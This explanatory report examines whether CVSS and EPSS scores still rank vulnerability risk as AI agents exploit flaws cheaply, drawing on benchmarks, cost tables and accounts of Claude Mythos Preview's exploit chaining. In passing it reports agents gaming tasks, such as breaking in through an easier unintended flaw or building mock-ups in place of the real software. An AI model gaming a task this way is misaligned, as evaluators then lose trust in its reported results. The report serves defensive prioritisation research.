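EPSS should cope better than CVSS with automated attackers because it has no fixed penalty for difficulty. Only 15 of the inputs to EPSS version 3 are CVSS metrics, and the model weights each according to the attack records. If automated attackers still prefer popular products with many exposed machines, vendor labels and online mentions will remain useful predictors. In tests, AI agents' success has shown little relation to EPSS scores, but this doesn't count against EPSS, which forecasts what attackers will do rather than what they could do.

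Published exploit code is the EPSS input most at risk of becoming unreliable. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on using teams of AI agents to test vulnerabilities, notes that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code without checking that the code works. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) adds that EPSS ignores how popular an exploit is on GitHub. These shortcuts were tolerable when writing an exploit took real effort, because the effort was a sign that someone was interested in the vulnerability.

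Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 vulnerabilities have public exploit code and attackers use 1,000 of those (20%) in a month, along with 500 of the other 95,000 (0.5%). Agents then publish code for another 45,000, chosen without regard to what attackers want, and the attackers don't change their behaviour. Of the 50,000 vulnerabilities that now have public code, attackers use about 1,240, or 2.5%. A model using only this input and the old rate would predict 10,000. Retraining would correct the forecast to 2.5%, but public code would then be a much weaker sign that a vulnerability is dangerous. If attackers instead have agents write exploits privately, the lack of public code no longer suggests that a vulnerability is safe.

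The real model also uses many other inputs, and its builders say version 5 is better at recognising code that may signal elevated risk. None of these studies measures how AI-written exploits have affected EPSS's accuracy. The closest evidence is an accident that affected version 2. Parla describes how the score for Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging library, fell by more than 30 points when a Metasploit module disappeared from public view, and recovered about 25 days later when the module returned, although the vulnerability itself had not changed.

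In Pinto's data, CISA listed 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities before EPSS had scored them, and a model that updates once a day can't help much against attacks that begin within hours. Those vulnerabilities were from 2024, so the gap existed before agents could write many exploits. Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts allow a rough check on whether it has grown since. Of the 2025 vulnerabilities in their study that CISA listed within about seven months of publication, 70% were in the catalog by day 30. For the first quarter of 2026, the figure was 75% (33 of 44). The increase is small and based on few vulnerabilities, and KEV dates record when CISA acted, which can be well after the first attack.

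Retraining should let EPSS catch up with a lasting change in attackers' habits, but only after the first wave of attacks. The gaps between versions have ranged from 12 to 24 months. During a gap, a newly popular kind of target can rise in the ranking only if it also has features that the existing model links to exploitation. EPSS's developers report that version 3 decayed slowly, which is reassuring about ordinary drift, but their report covers 2023 to 2025, before most of the change in attackers' tools.

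The obvious test would be to track version 4's accuracy month by month until it was replaced. Martinuz and Ceravolo's study comes close, because it covers two periods in which version 4 produced all the scores. Version 4 caught 40% of later KEV listings in 2025 and 27% (three of 11) in early 2026, as would be expected if attackers were moving away from the patterns it had learned. However, if the true rate had stayed at 40%, three or fewer out of 11 would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.

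More worryingly, EPSS could fail without anybody noticing. Carlini and colleagues expect agents to make small, obscure programs worth attacking, and signature-based sensors would often miss those attacks. The next version of EPSS would then be trained to treat such software as safe, and testing it against data from the same sensors would not reveal the error.

### Anthropic's advice and the replies

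In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a security guide that told defenders to patch everything in the KEV catalog first and then "use EPSS to prioritize the rest". An O'Reilly article says this appears to be the first time a leading AI laboratory has publicly endorsed a purpose-built predictive model for a defensive problem. Anthropic's own Mythos model prompted the guide. It finds so many vulnerabilities that the company advised teams to plan for ten times as many findings within two years.

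Putting KEV first is easy to defend. The Cyentia Institute found that a typical organisation can fix about ten times as many vulnerabilities as CISA adds to the catalog each month, so the catalog takes up little of its capacity. The chaining study's results also support putting KEV first. How to use the remaining capacity is more debatable, and Anthropic leaves each team to choose its own EPSS threshold.

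Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* agrees with the advice but argues that a global forecast doesn't account for an organisation's own systems: which machines attackers can reach, what protections are in place and what installing the patch would break. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells models trained on that information, but the argument is correct.

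Gordeychik objects to using a threshold at all, arguing on the blog SCADA StrangeLove that EPSS is useful for sorting vulnerabilities but not for "deciding what does not matter", which is what a threshold does. On his 2025 figures, a team that followed Anthropic's advice with a threshold of 1% would have had no prompt from EPSS to fix about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that CISA later added to its catalog. The team would have started on those only once they were in the catalog, after attackers had already exploited them elsewhere. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would cut that share to 46%, but the team would then have about eight times as many of that year's vulnerabilities to fix.

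## Tests of AI agents on vulnerabilities that carry scores

Records of attacks show which vulnerabilities criminals chose, but not what an AI agent could do with one that nobody has attacked. Several research teams have therefore given agents vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue and counted how many they could exploit. If agents have made CVSS a worse guide to risk, they should succeed about as often on vulnerabilities that CVSS rates as hard to exploit as on those it rates as easy.

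### Early tests

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal and the public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) within five attempts each, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. Nine other language models and two open-source scanning tools exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15.

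Thirteen of the 15 vulnerabilities had a CVSS score. GPT-4 exploited seven of the eight rated High or Critical and four of the five rated Medium. The two it failed to exploit had the lowest score in the set, 4.6, and the joint highest, 9.8. The agent couldn't operate the menus of one web application, and the researchers suspect that the other vulnerability's description confused it because the text was in Chinese, so neither failure had much to do with the vulnerability itself.

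For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, all published within six weeks in 2024. Reproducing each one by hand took them 5 to 24 hours. An agent succeeded if it did any of eight kinds of damage, such as making the site unresponsive or logging in as its administrator. The best agents, running on GPT-4o, exploited 13% of the vulnerabilities according to the paper's abstract. The results section gives a figure of 25% when they had the public description.

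Zhu and colleagues chose only vulnerabilities with a score of 9.0 or higher, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether the score matters. This also excluded nearly every vulnerability rated hard to exploit under CVSS. Under the version 3.1 formula, a vulnerability with High Attack Complexity can score at most 9.0, and only if every other metric has its worst value. One of the 40 vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.0 and the rest scored higher, so at least 39 had Low complexity. Any benchmark that selects vulnerabilities for high severity will have this problem, because difficulty of exploitation lowers the score.

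Agents have since become far better at these tasks. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports a 90% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, compared with 12.5% a year earlier for the best agents given a description. The test conditions differed, and the 90% comes from the benchmark's original version, in which auditors had found flaws. If the figure is roughly right, the model fails only about four of the benchmark's tasks, which leaves few failures to study.

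### Rebuilding the original software

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, worked on a much larger scale and didn't select by score. They took 841 CVEs in software with public source code, all published between June 2024 and May 2025. For each one, a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gathered the published information, installed the vulnerable version of the software, wrote an exploit, and wrote a program to check that the exploit worked. Other agents reviewed the work, partly to catch agents that had built a mock-up instead of installing the real software. The system, called CVE-GENIE, succeeded on 428 of the 841 CVEs (51%) in up to three runs, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

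Much of the difficulty was in installing the software. In a pilot with 60 vulnerabilities, the agents installed the right software for 32 and then exploited 16 of those. In the full study, they succeeded on 73% of the vulnerabilities in libraries and frameworks, which a single command can often install, but only 18% of those in desktop applications. Public demonstrations of an exploit helped somewhat. Across the 25 most common types of weakness, the agents succeeded on about 56% of the vulnerabilities that had one and 43% of those that didn't.

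Ullah and colleagues break their results down by type of software and type of weakness, but not by CVSS score or by Attack Complexity.

### FORGE and its correlations

The most direct test is *FORGE*, by Farooq Shaikh of the software company Dynatrace, which uses 603 of the same 841 CVEs. Instead of rebuilding the original software, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a small web application around the real vulnerable package for each CVE, and then attacked it. A different model, GPT-5 Mini, graded how far each attack got:

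| Outcome | CVEs |
|---|---|
| The agents could not build a working application | 179 |
| Level 0: no evidence of exploitation | 15 |
| Level 1: the attack triggered the vulnerability | 81 |
| Level 2: significant damage, such as stolen data | 295 |
| Level 3: full compromise | 33 |

The agents at least triggered the vulnerability in 409 of 603 cases (67.8%), at an average cost of $1.50 per CVE. Shaikh then compared the level each attack reached with the CVE's scores, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.016 for CVSS (p = 0.71) and 0.062 for EPSS (p = 0.13), and chance alone could easily produce either. The agents succeeded on 68.6% of the CVEs with the lowest EPSS forecasts and 62.5% of those with the highest, and their success rate varied just as little across CVSS severity bands. Shaikh concludes that the scores don't predict how far an attack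 on the vulnerable code will get.

With about 600 cases, a true correlation much above 0.1 would seldom produce a figure as low as 0.016. The study's weakness is how it defined success.

Of the 194 failures, 179 happened because the agents couldn't build an application to attack. When they did build a working one, they triggered the vulnerability in 96.5% of 424 cases. The overall success rate of 67.8% therefore mostly measures how hard it is to build a small application around a package, which neither CVSS nor EPSS was meant to predict. That difficulty depends heavily on the programming language. Building failed for 74% of the CVEs in Rust and 6% of those in PHP. The other 15 failures are too few to show a relationship with anything. The levels add some variation, but 70% of the working applications ended at Level 2, partly because the grading rules didn't allow certain types of weakness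 to go higher.

The EPSS comparison is also limited by a small sample. Nearly 95% of the CVEs had a forecast below 10%, which left only about 32 in the top band, and the 62.5% rate represents 20 of those. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 77%.

The two large tests hardly agree on which vulnerabilities AI agents can exploit, which is another reason for caution. The agents in *FORGE* triggered 72% of the vulnerabilities that CVE-GENIE had reproduced, but also 63% of those it had failed to reproduce. The correlation between the two sets of results on the same CVEs is only about 0.09, so a severity score could not agree closely with both. In these experiments, success seems to depend more on the set-up than on the vulnerability.

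Shaikh's test also removed much of the difficulty that CVSS measures. The agents built each application to be exploitable, with visible error messages, sample data to steal, and no firewall or other production defences. Many of the obstacles that lead to a High Attack Complexity rating come from the target's environment, and obstacles of this kind were mostly absent from the test. It also left out 37 memory-corruption vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, the type for which memory protections matter most. Shaikh acknowledges these limits, and that all the CVEs came from one dataset and may be unusually alike.

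*FORGE* therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that scores did not predict agents' success in this set-up. It does not show that scores fail to track risk, which also depends on the damage and on what attackers choose to do. The results do weaken the assumption that a low score means an attack is difficult, because under favourable conditions agents triggered low-scoring vulnerabilities as often as high-scoring ones, at a cost of a few dollars.

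A larger commercial test has a similar weakness, since its dataset consisted mostly of open-source software that runs in containers, which are easy to set up. The news site Forkast reports that the security company Quantro had agents attempt 3,029 CVEs between April and June 2026 and obtained verified exploits for 2,183 (72%). According to Quantro's *The $3 Exploit*, 73% of the exploitable CVEs had an EPSS score below 25%, and 89% were missing from the KEV catalog.

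The company presents these figures as proof that defenders are ignoring the wrong vulnerabilities, but nearly all CVEs have low EPSS scores, and very few are in the KEV catalog. The catalog includes 11% of Quantro's exploitable CVEs, which is several times the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Judging whether the scores help would require the same percentages for the 846 CVEs that the agents failed to exploit, and neither account gives them.

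### Stronger models and harder targets

Agents do much worse on difficult targets, even with 2026 models. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching on standard defences reduced their success substantially, but not to zero.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, tested memory corruption, which Shaikh had left out, in the kernels of Linux and Windows. A kernel is the core of an operating system. The agents didn't have to take over the machine, only to achieve one controlled effect, such as writing a particular value to a particular place in protected memory. A separate program checked whether they had. Claude Opus 4.6 did best:

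| What the agent had | Linux tasks solved (of 25) | Windows tasks solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Description and patch | 14 | 1 |
| Description, patch and a working demonstration | 23 | 8 |

The researchers warn against attributing the gap to the two operating systems, because the agents had different tools and tasks on each. They also didn't test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so the best agents of 2026 might have done better.

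Compared with the 96.5% in *FORGE*, these results suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on what surrounds the vulnerability. They don't show whether CVSS captures those surroundings, and no test of these stronger models appears to break down success by CVSS metric. The closest is *PACEbench* (2025), in which agents succeeded more often on CVEs that more people had solved, but that measures difficulty for people rather than the CVSS score.

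### What a success costs

The cost figures from these tests are hard to compare because some are per attempt, others are per CVE, and the tests define success differently. The costs below include only model fees. Where the researchers don't give a cost per success, the figure here is total spending divided by the number of successes.

| Test | Fee per attempt or CVE | Fee per success |
|---|---|---|
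| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | $3.52 per attempt | $8.80 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | $0.60 to $1.70 per attempt | Roughly $34 to $68 for the best agent |
| Ullah and colleagues, 2025 | $2.77 per CVE | About $5.40 |
| *FORGE*, 2026 | $1.50 per CVE | About $2.20 to trigger the vulnerability, $27 for full compromise |

The range for Zhu and colleagues' test is based on the two success rates they report and an assumed five attempts per vulnerability. The figure for Ullah and colleagues is based on the assumption that their average includes failed attempts.

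Exploiting well-defended software costs far more. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) cites work that Anthropic did with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which hundreds of runs costing about $4,000 in total produced two working exploits. That is about $2,000 per exploit, nearly a thousand times the cost of triggering a vulnerability in one of Shaikh's small applications. But in the profit inequality, $2,000 is still a small cost for an exploit that works on many machines.

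The cost of testing vulnerabilities in ordinary open-source software hardly matters any more. Shaikh estimates that testing all of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published in 2025 would cost about $72,000, but this assumes that CVEs in other software are as easy to test as those in open-source web software, which is unlikely.

In a pilot by Ullah and colleagues, a successful reproduction cost about $2 and took about 18 minutes, while a failed one cost up to $4 and took up to 35 minutes on average. They capped each run of the full study at $5 and 45 minutes, and the agents failed to reproduce 198 CVEs because they reached a limit. Some of these attempts might have succeeded with more money or time, so the success rate depends partly on the limits the researchers set.

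### Attack Complexity on its own

The Base score is the wrong thing to compare with agents' success, because it adds together how hard a vulnerability is to attack and how much damage the attack does. Suppose that High Attack Complexity halves an agent's chance of success, from 80% to 40%, and that a test has equal numbers of four kinds of vulnerability. All four are open to anyone on the network, with no account or user action needed:

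| Vulnerability | Version 3.1 score | Agents' success |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, total loss | 9.8 | 80% |
| High complexity, total loss | 8.1 | 40% |
| Low complexity, small information leak | 5.3 | 80% |
| High complexity, small information leak | 3.7 | 40% |

Agents succeed on 60% of the vulnerabilities scored 7.0 or higher and on 60% of those scored lower. Comparing only severity bands therefore misses that one of the metrics used to calculate the score predicts success very well.

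Attack Complexity also matters most for the claim that AI has made CVSS worse, because agents might overcome some of the obstacles it accounts for. If agents now succeed equally often on High- and Low-complexity vulnerabilities, the formula deducts up to 1.8 points for a difficulty that no longer stops them. If they still do much worse on High-complexity ones, the deduction remains reasonable, and AI must have made the score worse in some other way, if at all. Repeating the comparison with older and newer models would show whether the gap is closing.

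Nobody appears to have published this comparison, possibly because High complexity is fairly rare. *From Description to Score* (2025) tested how well language models assign CVSS metrics, and a simple baseline was right about Attack Complexity 83.85% of the time. If the baseline always chose the most common value, as seems likely, only about one vulnerability in six has High complexity, so a benchmark of 40 chosen at random would include six or seven.

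A rough version would need no new experiments. Ullah et al. and Shaikh have both released their results for individual CVEs, and the Attack Complexity of each CVE is public. If one in six is High, the 841 CVEs in the larger study include about 135 of them, enough to detect a gap of about 13 percentage points. Installation difficulty could still distort the answer, since programs with High-complexity vulnerabilities may be harder to install.

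### A better test

A proper test would pair High and Low vulnerabilities that have the same values for all the other metrics and are in similar kinds of software. Allodi and Massacci matched vulnerabilities in much the same way to compare exploited and unexploited ones. Detecting a fall in success from 60% to 45% would take about 170 vulnerabilities of each kind, so researchers would have to seek out High ones.

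People, rather than the agents under test, should install the software, so that installation failures don't count against the agents. They should use its usual configuration and leave its usual defences on, so that the obstacles behind a High rating are present. They would also need a working exploit for each vulnerability to prove that an attack is possible, which introduces a bias that is hard to avoid. Zhu and colleagues dropped every CVE that they couldn't reproduce. The hardest vulnerabilities are probably the most likely to be dropped, which would make High vulnerabilities look easier to exploit than they are.

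Researchers should then give each agent several attempts, because results vary widely between runs. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the 25 Linux tasks, with a working demonstration each time, it solved between 8 and 13 tasks per run and solved 21 of them at least once. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found similar inconsistency in 400 runs against a single target. Some failures also have nothing to do with the agent's ability. In the same study, the model provider's servers were overloaded during 32 runs, and 31 of these achieved nothing. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.4 declined 36 times for safety reasons, which is evidence about the model's training and not about the vulnerability.

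Testers also have to confirm which vulnerability the agent used. In CVE-Bench, one agent ignored the flaw in its instructions and broke in through an easier one on the login page. This was common in ExploitGym, where Claude Opus 4.6 reached the goal 36 times but only 15 counted as exploiting the intended vulnerability. Without this check, an agent could get credit for a High vulnerability by exploiting a Low one next to it, and the gap between them would look smaller than it is.

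Researchers should split the High complexity group by the kind of obstacle, as version 4.0 of CVSS already does in part. At least two analysts should check each label, because analysts often disagree. If a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12. Researchers should also record the cost of each success, because High complexity might make an attack more expensive without preventing it.

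Testing one model five times on each of 340 vulnerabilities would cost roughly $5,100 at about $3 per attempt, though harder targets would raise the cost. Preparing the targets would take 1,700 to 8,200 hours of skilled work if each took the 5 to 24 hours that Zhu and colleagues needed. This labour, much more than the model fees, probably explains why the test doesn't exist yet.

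## Whether what is hard for people is hard for AI agents

Until somebody runs that test, the evidence on Attack Complexity is indirect, and much of it comes from studies that compare agents' success with the time people need for the same tasks. Any scale written with human attackers in mind assumes that agents find roughly the same things hard as people do, even if agents work much faster.

Suppose an expert needs 10 hours to exploit one vulnerability and 100 hours to exploit another. If an agent is 50 times as fast at both, it needs 12 minutes for the first and two hours for the second. The second is still harder, so a score that deducts points for difficulty ranks them correctly, though it may deduct too many. But suppose the 100-hour exploit is mostly repetitive work, which the agent does 500 times as fast, and the 10-hour exploit requires work it does only five times as fast. The agent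 now needs two hours for the first vulnerability and 12 minutes for the second, so the score ranks them in the wrong order.

The order of difficulty could also stay the same but stop mattering. If an easy exploit and a hard one both cost a few dollars, the difference won't deter an attacker who expects to earn thousands.

### Human time as a yardstick

In August 2024, tasks that were hard for people also seemed to be hard for AI agents. *Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. Without step-by-step guidance, agents running on the best models at the time solved only tasks that human teams had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken people 24 hours and 54 minutes.

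Researchers have since measured this relationship using the time horizon, a metric borrowed from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They estimate how long each task takes a person, have a model attempt every task, and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

Three groups have done this for cybersecurity. The figures come from Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, from a 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute):

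| Study | Horizon | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 6 minutes (best models) | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | About 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The groups roughly agree on how fast the horizons are growing but not on how long they are. A horizon of six minutes in June 2025, doubling every five months, would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when the two models that Lyptus tested were new. Lyptus measured ten times that. Part of the gap probably comes from the human times used to calculate the horizons. Competition records give the fastest team's time rather than a typical expert's, and Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, accepts that this may be why the first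 horizons were so short.

AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and leaving out any single model shifts the later figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above the trend.

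Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. If Mythos Preview failed any task in the set, it was one that takes experts less than eight hours. The longest task takes experts 12 hours, so AISI can't tell whether the time experts need would start to predict failure again on longer tasks.

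A time horizon is also an average, so a smooth trend line can hide many exceptions. AISI says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. These exceptions matter little for the trend, but CVSS rates vulnerabilities one by one, so each exception is a vulnerability ranked in the wrong place. CVSS also doesn't record human time, so even a perfect match between human time and agents' success wouldn't validate its Attack Complexity metric.

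Human skill also seems to be becoming a weaker predictor of success. When researchers at the policy institute RAND gave people eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, the harder offensive cyber challenges remained very difficult, even for participants with some security background. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, users with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents.

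### Friction and hard barriers

Attacks that are hard for people mainly because they are tedious may be easier for agents. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's April account of the model, that some defences only make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible". A model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly, so they expect these defences to become considerably weaker. They expect hard barriers to remain useful, such as KASLR, which randomises where the kernel sits in memory, and W^X, which stops a program from running anything in memory that it can also write to.

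CVSS 4.0 rates Attack Complexity as High when an attacker must get past almost exactly those defences. FIRST names address space randomisation and data execution prevention, which works on much the same principle as W^X. Race conditions, which an attacker wins by trying repeatedly, come under a separate metric, Attack Requirements. If Carlini and colleagues are right, this split happens to separate much of the friction from the barriers, and High complexity should still indicate a harder attack when the attacker uses an agent. The published score barely reflects the distinction, because the formula usually deducts about the same for either metric.

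But Mythos Preview got past KASLR repeatedly. It wrote several exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, and some of them used one vulnerability to learn the memory addresses KASLR hides and another to attack the kernel. A "hard" barrier here seems to mean one that forces the attacker to find another vulnerability. That protection depends on vulnerabilities being scarce, and Mythos Preview has found thousands.

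Secrets that differ for each target seem to offer stronger protection, since the attacker has to obtain a new one for every victim. But Mythos Preview found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries that could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications without the secret.

It is hard to say how much weaker friction has become, because Anthropic's researchers didn't compare the two kinds of defence. They do show that agents' ability to write exploits changed abruptly. In an experiment on patched flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer that confines the damage, so these weren't attacks on a complete Firefox. Professional testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.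 This is good evidence that agents are faster, but weaker evidence on whether the order of difficulty has changed.

One result suggests that defences that only slow attackers down can still stop an AI agent when combined. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. The flaws it did exploit require an account on the machine. Other things being equal, CVSS scores remote flaws higher than local ones, so for this software it would tend to rank the flaws the agent failed to exploit above those it exploited. A successful remote exploit would, however, be much worse than a local one.

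Analysts can also be wrong about whether a defence applies. Mythos Preview exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used for servers, that gave a stranger on the network complete control. Carlini and colleagues say they might have thought the flaw unexploitable from the source code, because a standard protection appeared to block it. Attempting the exploit showed that the protection didn't cover the affected code. An analyst who relied on the source code would have rated attack complexity High instead of Low, which lowers a CVSS 3.1 score by up to 1.8 points. Cheap agents make such mistakes easier for both defenders and attackers to discover.

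### A jump in exploiting, less clearly in finding

Anthropic was describing its own product, so an outside check is useful. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

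Epoch AI's review also makes the model's 17% success rate on *ExploitGym* look better. The benchmark's builders told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack the test requires, so the success rate on feasible tasks was closer to 27%.

Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, High and Critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the model. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

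The distinction between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities matters for CVSS because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability. The score therefore doesn't depend on how hard a flaw was to find. If agents only got better at finding flaws, the list of scored vulnerabilities would get longer, but its order wouldn't become wrong. The clearer jump was in exploiting, which includes getting past the defences that lower a score under Attack Complexity. Better finding still matters indirectly, since an attacker who knows of more vulnerabilities has more to combine.

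### Several modest vulnerabilities in one attack

CVSS rates vulnerabilities one at a time. FIRST offers guidance for scoring chains, which are attacks that exploit several vulnerabilities in a row, but says chaining is not a formal metric. The analyst lists each vulnerability in the chain with its own score and may add a score for the whole chain. The chain's score combines the exploitability values of the least restrictive vulnerability with the impact values of the most damaging one. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a stranger on the network run code with limited effects if a user interacts with it, and another gives total control to anyone with an ordinary account on the machine. The first flaw supplies the access the second needs, so FIRST scores the chain as total control for a stranger.

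Under CVSS version 3.1, two Medium vulnerabilities can combine to give a High score. A network vulnerability that needs a user's help and lets the attacker read and alter a little data scores 5.4. A local vulnerability with High Attack Complexity that lets an ordinary user read and alter everything scores 6.3. An organisation that fixes only vulnerabilities scoring 7.0 or above would leave both in place. If the first gives the attacker the foothold needed for the second, the pair scores 8.1 under FIRST's rule for chained vulnerabilities.

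That figure ignores the second vulnerability's High complexity because the exploitability values come from the first. Keeping the High value lowers the pair's score to 6.8, below the threshold again. The pair's urgency therefore depends on whether the second vulnerability's obstacle still hinders attackers. FIRST's rule, which ignores that obstacle, may be more accurate for AI agents than it was for people.

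The rule helps only if an analyst already knows which vulnerabilities fit together. Vendors score flaws in their own products, but a chain can run through several vendors' products. A network with 200 unfixed vulnerabilities contains 39,800 ordered pairs. Most obviously don't connect, but no published score covers the ones that do. However, fixing any one link breaks a chain, so a policy of fixing everything scored 7.0 or higher protects against every chain with at least one such link. The dangerous chains are those made up entirely of lower-scored vulnerabilities the organisation has decided can wait.

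Skilled people have long chained vulnerabilities together, and there is now good evidence that agents can too. A single flaw in a Linux system often permits only one forbidden action, but Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Cheng and colleagues say that this ability to assemble complete attacks concerned them most in internal testing. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the leading models' success rate on its hardest tier of tasks, which require chaining several vulnerabilities, rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn.

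The evidence most relevant to scoring is thinner. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both had early access to Mythos Preview, noted that it could chain low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits, and that this helped them decide which low-severity flaws to fix. Scoring flaws one at a time can miss such chains. But the review gives no count of the low-severity flaws that turned out to matter, and if only a handful among thousands did, a team that ignored them was taking a reasonable risk. People also helped with some of the chains, as in the browser attacks, where Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to make its exploits more severe.

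### Failures, budgets and hints

Agents also fail in ways that human difficulty wouldn't predict. AISI has built two simulated networks for testing whole attacks, and the attack with fewer steps has been harder for agents. One attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The other, an attack on an industrial control system, takes only seven steps. No model had completed it until the newer version of Mythos Preview did, in three of ten attempts.

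Neither network has active defenders, and the agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore declines to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Experts work more slowly when they have to avoid detection, and these tests don't show how much this constraint would hinder an agent.

An agent's results also depend heavily on its budget. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. Lyptus Research found that a larger budget lengthened a time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An obstacle that stops an agent with a $10 budget may not stop the same agent with $100, and neither value of Attack Complexity can account for that difference.

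Hints can also make a flaw easier for a model to exploit. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. That success rate covers only the flaws the model chose, and in a few cases it referred to exploit walkthroughs that people had already published. A flaw that is hard to exploit for the first time may be easy for a model that has read the solution, so old and famous vulnerabilities may be easier targets regardless of their complexity. Most of the successes that Anthropic could describe in detail were also in open-source software. For closed products, the researchers first had the model reconstruct the source code from the finished program.

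Agents sometimes find flaws that they cannot turn into working exploits, as when Mythos Preview discovered a memory error in a program that isolates a cloud service's customers from one another. Carlini and colleagues thought that crashing the host would be easy, so the agent's difficulty was with a more ambitious attack, which a person would also expect to be hard.

### When attackers could have these abilities

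Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so criminals may not be able to do everything it can. Open-weight models are the better guide to criminals' capabilities because anyone can download and run them privately. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw the model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity as of 16 October 2026, based on the score of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best open-weight model on its index. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from narrow tasks and the longer one from simulated networks, where open models stalled sooner.

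Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026. If open models trail by six to seven months, an equally capable one would appear in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce that jump. If they follow the older trend, they would reach the same level around May or June 2027. Either way, defenders have months rather than years, and less time against attackers who get round the safeguards on closed models.

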